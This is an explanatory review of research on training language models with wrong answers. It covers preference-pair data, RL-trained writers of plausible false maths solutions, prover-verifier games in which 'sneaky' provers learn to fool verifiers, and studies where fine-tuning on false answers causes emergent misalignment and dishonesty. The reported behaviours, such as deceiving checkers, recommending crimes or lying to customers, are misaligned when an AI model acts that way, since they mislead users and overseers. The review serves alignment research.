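Changing the chosen answer moved the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. In a separate test with identical chosen answers, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The rejected answer still matters somewhat, since the worst rejected answers gave the best result on both benchmarks in the table and raised the TruthfulQA score by about three points.

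The paper also proves that DPO with a small $\beta$ nearly reduces to imitating the chosen answers if the rejected ones are fresh, unselected samples from the model in training. The Australian example shows why. If each penalty is weighted by how often the model gives that answer, the changes to Sydney's score add up to $0.70\times(-0.30) + 0.29\times0.70 + 0.01\times0.70 = 0$, and the changes to the other two scores also add up to zero. The penalties cancel because some fall on the right answer. Sampled mistakes are more useful because someone has picked out the wrong answers. In the paper's test of the theorem, imitation scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and DPO with fresh samples scored 37.6.

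Rejected answers may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the chosen answers mainly push the model towards the answers in its training data, but suggests that the rejected answers may help DPO generalise better than imitation. Wrong answers written on instruction need to provide that kind of benefit. The closest evidence that they can is SeaPO's severity test, in which the choice of requested errors affected the benchmark average, though SeaPO trained mainly with KTO instead of DPO.

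Whether the model would actually give a rejected answer may matter more than how bad the answer is. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mixed in a 10 percent share of rejected answers sampled from the model itself, and kept the chosen answers at the same high quality, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. A 20 percent share did no better, and with poor chosen answers the gain was under two points. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. A developer who has instructed wrong answers could easily try the same mixture, but the experiment started from ordinary preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether the mixture would help.

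## Can a model be trained to write more convincing wrong answers?

Reinforcement learning can make a model's wrong answers more convincing than prompting usually can, at least in maths. It is less clear that these answers make better training data, because the measured gains are small.

### Why asking is often not enough

A convincing wrong solution needs reasoning that looks sound and a result that is false. These requirements conflict because a model that reasons carefully tends to reach the right answer, and a deliberate break in the argument is usually easy to see. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) want an error in which each step looks reasonable and only the combination fails.

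Other researchers have met both problems. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), the model sometimes still solved easy problems correctly, so the researchers swapped operators and flipped signs to get wrong answers. Such edits can leave superficial traces that a model learns to exploit, which is one reason *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses another method. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a plain prompt for bugs produced mostly superficial one-line changes.

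A model also needs some idea of the right answer to be sure of avoiding it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gave the deceptive model the correct answer so that it didn't have to solve the problem first.

### Rewarding a model for being wrong

Di and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rather than instructions, to get a model to write wrong answers. Their method, Plausible Negative Samples (PNS), rewards wrong answers to maths problems, where the usual training rewards right ones.

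It starts with a reward model for the quality of solutions. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem, paired right ones with wrong ones, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to score the right ones higher. They added a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that keeps the scores centred on zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) + \lambda(r_w+r_l)^2.$$

On pairs of right and wrong solutions to MATH problems, the finished reward model picked the right one 81 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4.1.

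The researchers then trained a second model, the writer, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The writer produces eight solutions to each problem, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. With the paper's default weights, the reward for a solution $y$ is

$$r_{\text{PNS}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}}(y) + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if it is well formed and its answer is wrong,}\\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{if it is well formed and its answer is right,}\\ -1 & \text{if it is badly formed.}\end{cases}$$

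Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is an LLM judge's rating of the written reasoning, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A well-formed wrong solution earns at least 1 point and a right one at most 0.5, so the writer always does better by being wrong. Each part of the reward blocks a different way of earning points cheaply:

| Part | What it checks | What it prevents |
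|---|---|---|
| Format | The reasoning and the final answer are in the required places, and an LLM judge finds actual working | Output that counts as wrong only because the grader can't find an answer, and bare guesses |
| Answer | The final answer differs from the known one | Correct solutions among the rejected answers |
| Reward model | The solution looks like good mathematics | Obvious mistakes |
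| Rounding of that score | The score is one of eleven levels from −3.5 to 3.5 | Exploiting tiny differences in the score |
| Reasoning judge | The steps are relevant and support the conclusion, without repetition or needless mixing of languages | A general decline in the quality of the writing |

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a PNS solution at 3.34, a correct solution at 3.21 and a sampled mistake at −3.13. After rounding, the PNS solution would earn the full half point for looking convincing, and the sampled mistake would earn about 0.04.

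None of the prompts listed in the paper contains an instruction to answer wrongly. The writer apparently gets an ordinary maths question, along with a system prompt to give a well-reasoned reply, and answers wrongly because training has rewarded wrong answers. Strictly speaking, then, it doesn't write wrong answers on instruction.

### How convincing the answers are

Di and colleagues used the reward model to score correct solutions, PNS solutions and sampled mistakes. They then compared the score distributions by Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. PNS solutions scored closer to the correct solutions, at a distance of 1.12, than sampled mistakes did, at 3.70. The experiments on arithmetic and Sudoku had suggested the opposite, since models in those experiments recognised injected errors more easily than natural ones.

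But the comparison favours PNS in two ways. The model that writes the wrong answers was trained to score well with this reward model, and the reward model was trained to give sampled mistakes low scores. The distances show that the training worked, but not that another judge, or a person, would find these errors hard to spot. A high score can also be misleading. *Reward Under Attack* (Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami, 2026) concludes that current reward models for reasoning steps detect fluency more than sound logic.

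The researchers also had another language model classify the errors. Most of the sampled errors were faulty reasoning or false premises, while PNS errors were more often wrong facts, theorems or definitions inside a coherent argument. This classification doesn't depend on the reward model, so it is better evidence that the writer produces a different kind of error.

### Small gains and a misleading average

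To test the answers as training data, Di and colleagues took three models already trained on maths with ordinary reinforcement learning. They paired each model's correct solutions with wrong ones from the writer, then trained that model on the pairs with DPO. The table gives the paper's averages over seven benchmarks, five in maths and two in science.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
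|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Then imitation of wrong solutions | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| Then DPO with sampled mistakes | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Then DPO with answers from a writer trained on an LLM judge's ratings | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| Then DPO with PNS | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

PNS is the only addition that raises all three averages, but by just 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03 percent over models trained with reinforcement learning. That number matches PNS's lead over imitation of wrong solutions for the 7-billion-parameter model (39.89 against 37.86), not its gain over reinforcement learning alone.

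The averages are also too low, because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives 45.06 before PNS and 45.59 after it for the larger Qwen model, 36.73 and 37.36 for the smaller one, and 28.03 and 28.31 for Llama. The ranking stays the same, and the gains are still under one point.

Several individual scores fell:

| Model | Benchmark | Before PNS | After PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
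| Qwen2.5-7B | Olympiad problems | 42.67 | 40.89 |
| | AMC | 50.48 | 49.28 |
| | GPQA | 39.90 | 36.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Olympiad problems | 32.44 | 31.85 |
| | AMC | 33.73 | 33.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AMC | 22.65 | 20.24 |
| | ARC | 69.80 | 69.03 |

AMC is a school maths competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Most of the larger Qwen model's improvement comes from ARC, a school science test, where its score rose from 85.67 to 90.44. Its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly, from 38.30 to 38.11. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition than AMC, rose from 11.00 to 14.67 percent, but that is only about one more problem solved on a 30-problem exam.

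The comparison with sampled mistakes looks more favourable to PNS, since pairs with sampled mistakes lowered all three averages. After training on those pairs, the smaller Qwen model and Llama both scored 21.21 percent on GPQA, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among its four options. The training may have disrupted something basic, such as how the models present their answers, so part of the drop may have little to do with how convincing the mistakes were. The result supports PNS as the safer choice in this set-up, but it is weak evidence that sampled mistakes are worse training data in general.

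The same writer model supplied the wrong answers for all three models, so PNS isn't strictly self-generated data. Even the larger Qwen model, which has the same origin as the writer, differed from it because it had been trained towards right answers rather than wrong ones. The other two, a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model, learned from errors that they might rarely make themselves.

### Which parts of the reward matter

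In a further experiment, Di and colleagues removed parts of the reward and trained a new writer each time. They ran DPO on the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reinforcement learning first.

| Reward for the writer | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without the check for a wrong answer | 26.99 | 49.76 |
| Without the format check | 31.54 | 55.65 |
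| Without the reward model's score | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| With that score unrounded | 32.34 | 59.44 |

Removing the check for a wrong answer did the most harm, because some of the rejected answers may then have been correct. The run without the reward model is the best evidence that plausibility itself matters. Its wrong answers still had the proper format and readable reasoning, but training on them left the model worse at maths than before. That fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses make the most useful negative examples. Leaving the score unrounded did almost as much harm as removing it, which the researchers attribute to the writer model raising its score without better reasoning. They also report that removing the reasoning judge hurt performance, but their table has no row for it.

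### Training the checker as well

PNS keeps its reward model fixed, so the writer can keep exploiting the same weakness. If the checker also trains, it can learn from the wrong answers it accepted. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), mainly to make correct solutions easier for people to check.

In their game, a large model called the prover solves grade-school maths problems under one of two prompts. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed, correct explanation. The sneaky one asks for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid for the user. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores the solutions. Each round goes as follows:

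1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from provers trained in earlier rounds.
2. Train a fresh copy of the starting prover with PPO. Under the helpful prompt, reward solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. Under the sneaky prompt, reward solutions that are incorrect and convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again.

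The flaws became subtler over the rounds. In an early sneaky solution, the prover adds 45 and 90 minutes to get 110, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it counts four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that error. People working under a time limit also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten participants, and the researchers consider the study's design flawed.

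### A shortcut that a wrong-answer reward can create

Kirchner and colleagues also tested a reward that closely resembles the one in PNS. A solution received the verifier's score if its answer was right or wrong as the prompt required, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked less well because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. The sneaky style thus gave the verifier a shortcut for identifying wrong answers.

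The reward that worked better gave a penalty of −1 to any solution that the verifier rated no more convincing than average, whether or not its answer suited the prompt. The classifier easily separated the two kinds of solution in early rounds, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

Di and colleagues don't report a test of this kind. Their quality scores may keep the writer's style close to normal, but the target model writes the chosen answers and a different model writes the rejected ones, so the target model could learn to tell them apart by author instead of by correctness.

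### Do the checkers catch natural mistakes?

Kirchner and colleagues found that the verifier improved somewhat on natural errors, which were mistakes sampled from the helpful prover. When the verifier picked the best of the helpful prover's solutions, half of them right and half wrong, its choice was right more often in later rounds. However, the verifier had also trained on earlier helpful solutions, including wrong ones, so the sneaky solutions may not have caused the improvement.

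*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for self-play critic, tests this more directly. It sets two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other in a game. One copy rewrites a correct step of a maths solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether the step is right. The rewriter first learned from real mistakes in PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. A rewritten step counts as wrong only if a solver reaches the correct answer at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. The rewriter wins if the critic accepts such a step.

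The researchers tested the critic on steps that people had labelled, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones:

| Test | Before the game | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, overall score | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, right steps accepted | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, right steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.2% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 52.8% |

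So practice against deliberate errors can carry over to natural ones, though it did not in the arithmetic and Sudoku experiments. But the critic caught only slightly more errors on PRM800K, and it caught fewer on DeltaBench. Its DeltaBench average still rose because it accepted many more correct steps. DeltaBench includes long solutions by reasoning models, whereas the critic had trained on short ones.

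The game also helps only if the two sides are well matched. The rewriter from the first round beat the critic from the same round 13.2 percent of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. The researchers reached 77.7 percent by pairing that rewriter with the weaker original critic, which it beat 32.5 percent of the time.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a similar game between two Llama-3.1-8B models. The writer gets 1 point for a wrong step that the checker accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the checker catches, and −1 for a correct step. On a problem about rolling a die, the writer at first miscounted the odd faces and later averaged probabilities without weighting them. The checker matched human labels on part of PRM800K more closely than the other methods did. It still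 failed to flag solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the writer struggled to produce such errors, which would have given the checker little chance to learn from them.

A deceptive model can also invent errors in correct solutions. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) uses such a critic to teach the model that wrote the solutions when to keep its answer.

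### Errors that are hard but unrealistic

These games are easier to run with software, because tests can show that a program is broken. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), one 7-billion-parameter model both inserts bugs and repairs them. It earns the full reward for inserting a bug if it can then fix that bug in 25 to 75 percent of attempts. The reward does not favour realistic bugs, and the model drifted towards odd ones. Its success at repairing bugs made by people rose at first and later fell.

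To counter the drift, the researchers collected 900 reference bugs, half of them made or edited by people and half sampled mistakes by two models. They rewarded new bugs for resembling these and mixed some of the reference bugs into the repair training. The table shows the share of bugs fixed:

| Source of the bugs | Untrained | Plain game | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted by people | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
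| Model's failed code, edited by people | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Sampled from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Sampled from gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |

The plain game helped most with bugs that people had inserted deliberately and with mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, but it barely helped with the smaller model's mistakes. Reference bugs helped far more than the plain game with mistakes sampled from both models. Mixing reference bugs into the repair training raised the overall average by only 0.4 points without the reward for resemblance, and by 7.0 points with it. Rewarding difficulty alone therefore seems a poor substitute for examples of real mistakes, though as few as 50 reference bugs brought an improvement.

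Games with whole software projects have transferred better. The model in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems. To write bugs, it was instructed to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history, rather than just to make a mistake.

### Who learns to deceive, and what else changes

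In PNS and both games with maths critics, the writer of wrong answers has its own weights, and a developer can discard it after use. *SWE-growth* (2026), a game with software bugs, starts the bug writer and the repairer from the same model but updates them separately. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of weights for the helpful and the sneaky prover, with a separate verifier. Choi and colleagues normally used one set for both roles, and using separate weights did not stop the drift towards unrealistic bugs.

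Practice in deception might affect a model's ordinary answers if both use the same weights. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, and thought this might be because it shared weights with the sneaky one. But a loss of accuracy on the same maths problems is little evidence about honesty. They also restarted the prover in every round, so any side effects could not build up from one round to the next.

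Di, Kirchner, Chen and their colleagues report no test in their main experiments of whether a model trained to write convincing errors became less truthful on unrelated questions. The PNS writer would be especially useful to test because it gives false answers without being told to, and narrow training on bad answers has sometimes led to emergent misalignment.

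## What happens to a model that is trained to produce false answers?

Writing a false answer on request leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Training makes the model less likely to give that answer if it is used as a rejected answer, and more likely if it is used as a target. Discussions of deliberate falsehood often confuse these three cases. Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad answers, is known mainly from experiments that used the bad answers as targets. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a set of answers.

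Some preference pipelines come close to training a model to produce false answers, though they aren't supposed to. In PNS, reinforcement learning rewards the writer model for wrong solutions. Ren and Sutherland's recipe includes training the model to imitate the rejected answers. A false answer can also become the chosen one when a judge relabels the answers or when RRM adds extra pairs.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow bad advice

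In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They discovered that the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, extended the experiment to the kind of text that a preference pipeline uses as rejected answers. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. The researchers then told it to write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. A judge model counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control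 people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Every set of wrong answers produced significant misalignment, and the sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found this effect. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, 27 to 35 percent of replies to 168 unrelated prompts were misaligned.

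Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd replies, which the judge counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers under a prompt asking it to be wrong, so the text might carry traces of the character it adopted to comply. The models trained on that text might therefore have picked up the instruction itself. To address this, the researchers repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader returned only a score, which was higher for inaccurate code or advice. Misalignment still appeared in many of the four fields tested (code, health, law and car maintenance), even though the researchers used only versions of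 the model that gave incoherent replies less than 5 percent of the time. This is the nearest published test of what training might do to the PNS writer, although it did not cover maths.

### The persona explanation

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If $h$ is the list of numbers in GPT-4o's middle layer at some token, then

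$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of entry $k$ and $a_k$ is its strength. The dictionary had 2.1 million entries, with 64 active at any one token.

The researchers picked the 1,000 entries whose strength rose most during fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added a multiple of each entry's vector $d_k$ to the activity of the original GPT-4o, or subtracted it from the activity of a misaligned version. Adding one entry made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The texts that activated this entry most were quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". The rise in its strength separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several other influential entries responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

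The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned during its original training to imitate the speech of many kinds of character. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, so it lowers the loss efficiently. But that character also gives other harmful advice, such as recommending bank robbery. After o3-mini was trained on bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned such a character explicitly, in one case a "bad boy persona".

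The interventions are good evidence that these entries can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence about honesty, because the researchers selected the entries by their effect on a score for malice. Adding the toxic persona entry led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm entries did produce factual errors. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona could therefore miss a model that had become less truthful without becoming malicious.

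### How much bad data it takes, and whether good data undoes it

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25 percent of the set, while insecure code had only a mild effect at 75 percent. The toxic persona entry was already stronger at 5 percent, when the models' answers to the 44 questions still looked normal.

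The GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code recovered quickly when the researchers fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous reply. (The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5 percent, but did less than secure code to stop the model from writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had declined after 180 steps but not fully returned to normal.

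A low rate of misaligned replies to the standard questions can be misleading, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of replies to the standard questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that had the model format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one trained on 90 percent.

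The same thing happens without code. One model was trained on a set of recipes in which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned replies to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its replies were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it with the bad data. After further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies 0.1 percent of the time on the standard questions and 0.41 percent with the Python prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. So benign training removes most of the effect, but a developer checking for recovery should also use prompts that resemble the bad data. For a model trained on false answers to trivia, these would presumably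 be quiz-style questions about other subjects.

### Tests that compare answers with beliefs

A model can become less honest without recommending crimes. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests, the model scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, but it more often gave confident answers to questions it could not answer without tools it lacked.

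In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly. They fine-tuned three open models on existing datasets of code, maths and medical advice, each of which came in correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the errors from the effect of fine-tuning.

Their main test was MASK, which first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else. In one example, the model knows that investigators found harmful substances in a product and has to talk to a customer about it. If it tells the customer that the product is healthy, its answer counts as dishonest. These are the honesty scores on three parts of MASK after training on maths, where higher is more honest:

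| Model | Part of MASK | Before training | Correct maths | Subtle errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Provided facts | 47.8 | 56.9 | 46.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Provided facts | 58.8 | 62.8 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| | Disinformation | 44.1 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 46.4 |
| | Statistics | 50.0 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Provided facts | 32.1 | 37.6 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| | Disinformation | 28.0 | 36.8 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
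| | Statistics | 54.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 9.4 |

Training on severe maths errors lowered honesty about provided facts in all three models, by 17.5 to 26.3 points compared with training on correct maths. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which Di and colleagues trained their PNS writer.

The other rows are much less consistent. Training on wrong maths raised Qwen3-32B's disinformation score from 36.8 to 88.0, so by this measure it became far more honest. The statistics scores fell sharply even after training on correct maths, which suggests that fine-tuning on short maths solutions disrupted something other than honesty. The scoring could also matter. The researchers compared answers with the model's belief "or the ground truth", so a model that has only learned to be wrong may look dishonest.

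The second test, DeceptionBench, measures how often a model's written reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer does not. Llama's deception rate was 24.0 percent after training on correct maths and 31.1 percent after training on severely wrong maths. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was slightly lower after the severely wrong maths, at 20.0 percent compared with 21.7 percent after the correct maths.

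### Does one percent of bad data do damage?

The best-known claim in the paper is that 1 percent of bad data can lower honesty by more than 20 percent. To test small shares, Hu and colleagues added wrong medical advice to 10,000 ordinary instruction examples from a dataset called Alpaca. For Llama-3.1-8B, the honesty scores were:

| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
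| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary examples only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| With 1% wrong advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| With 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| With 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| With 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| With 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| With 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The measured effect depends on the baseline. With 1 percent of wrong advice, Llama scored 12.4 points lower on provided facts than after fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone, a relative drop of about 20 percent, but 2.6 points higher than before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples is the better baseline because it isolates the effect of the bad advice. On disinformation, Llama scored lower with the 1 percent mixture than at either baseline. On statistics, the ordinary examples caused the whole drop. Qwen2.5-7B's score on provided facts fell more than Llama's, by 25 percent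 compared with the original model and by more than 30 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The results on DeceptionBench are weaker. Llama's deception rate fluctuated with no clear trend as the share of bad data increased. Qwen's rose from 18.9 percent with no bad data to 22.8 percent with 2 percent bad data and 26.3 percent with 20 percent. The first of these increases amounts to seven more deceptive answers out of about 180. The increase disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca with another ordinary dataset. Qwen's rate was then 25.2 percent without bad data and between 19.2 and 25.4 percent with it.

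Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that larger models are vulnerable too, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They repeated the mixture test on four open models with between 27 and 235 billion parameters, again adding wrong medical advice to Alpaca. When the wrong advice made up 1 percent of the mixture, dishonesty on provided facts rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 points for Seed-OSS-36B. Larger shares made every model more dishonest, and they conclude that 1 to 5 percent is enough to cause substantial dishonesty.

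These increases are relative to each model before any fine-tuning, so they include any effect of the Alpaca examples. For Llama, those examples had raised honesty on provided facts, which would make the measured increase too small, but they could have had the opposite effect on other models. The two studies also share several researchers and much of their method. A separate team would need to repeat the test, with ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, before a developer could treat 1 percent as a threshold. Wang and colleagues found no malicious replies at 5 percent, but that doesn't contradict either study because they tested for malice rather than dishonesty.

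Biased feedback can also put false text, such as false reassurance, into the training targets, even when nobody asks for a falsehood. Hu and colleagues simulated users of an AI therapist, including biased users who wanted approval for harmful plans, such as a recovering alcoholic's plan to start drinking again. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the conversations that users had rated highest. Its deception rate was 27.9 percent when none of the users were biased, 30.5 percent when a tenth were, and 36.5 percent when all were. With KTO, which also used the lowest-rated conversations as bad examples, the rate was 32.2 percent when all users were biased.

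### False answers with nothing harmful in them

Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so a model trained on it might learn to harm people rather than to deceive them. Wrong answers to maths and trivia questions remove most of that ambiguity, and they are closer to what RISE or PNS produces.

*Knowingly Wrong*, the most detailed study of such answers, used false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question on instruction, then rewrote it three times, each time to make it more wrong. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness with 1,672 questions each. For a problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution made one slip and got 110, while a very wrong one misread most of the problem and got 240. Answers about the location of the Eiffel Tower ranged from Madrid to "floating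 in the Gulf of Mexico".

The researchers deleted the instructions and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. In maths, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme, while the model lost little ability. The other three fields showed the same pattern. The less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

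After this training, the model gave false answers to open questions, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the true ones. The researchers suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested this with 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. One set of training answers came from a prompt to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. Another came from a prompt describing a world in which the same outcome had happened. Training on the second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of those models came to represent the false outcome as true. Because the false claim was the same in both sets, the amount of falsehood can't explain the difference.

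A simpler factor, the size of the imitation loss, may also contribute. The loss is an answer's negative log-probability, so it is largest on the answers that are least probable under the model. It is 0.69 for an answer with a probability of one in two and 13.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. A set of absurd answers may therefore change the model more than a set of near misses, whatever the model believes. In a related result, Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on false trivia answers showed stronger conditional misalignment when the answers were less probable under the model. Those runs had an added system prompt, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

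These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that subtle errors are slightly worse than obvious ones. One possible reason is that "subtle" covers different kinds of error. GPT-4o wrote its subtle errors as deliberate falsehoods and could probably have identified them as false, whereas a model may barely detect a slip that turns 108 into 110. The subject could also explain the difference, since an inconspicuous error in health advice may do more harm than an absurd one. No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

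Natural mistakes seem to be much safer training targets. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 low-quality answers that people had written to maths questions. Versions of the model that stayed coherent gave misaligned replies less than 1 percent of the time, and the toxic persona entry barely responded. By contrast, training on maths errors that GPT-4o wrote on request had caused broad misalignment. This suggests that deliberate errors are worse to imitate than honest ones, but the two datasets also used different questions, and people wrote one while a model wrote the other. The missing comparison is between a model's sampled mistakes and its instructed wrong answers to the same questions.

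Content filters offer little protection against such data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any dataset about the 12 events, and an LLM judge flagged at most 1.2 percent. But both flagged at least 76 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Incoherence and the choice of questions

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write coherently, and a judge may then mistake incoherent text for misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that some models trained on human-written data became both incoherent and apparently misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps, even when the human answers were good. With the synthetic wrong answers, the misalignment remained after they excluded incoherent replies, so incoherence can't explain the main result.

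The results also depend on the test questions. Many studies use just eight, one of which asks how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice will answer this question badly even if its behaviour hasn't changed more broadly, so the paper excludes replies on the subject the model was trained on. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that weak datasets and experimental designs lead researchers to read too much into such behaviour.

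Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, removes items from the training field, and measures coherence and ability separately. The score for each kind compares the rate of misbehaviour after training, $r'$, with the rate before it, $r$:

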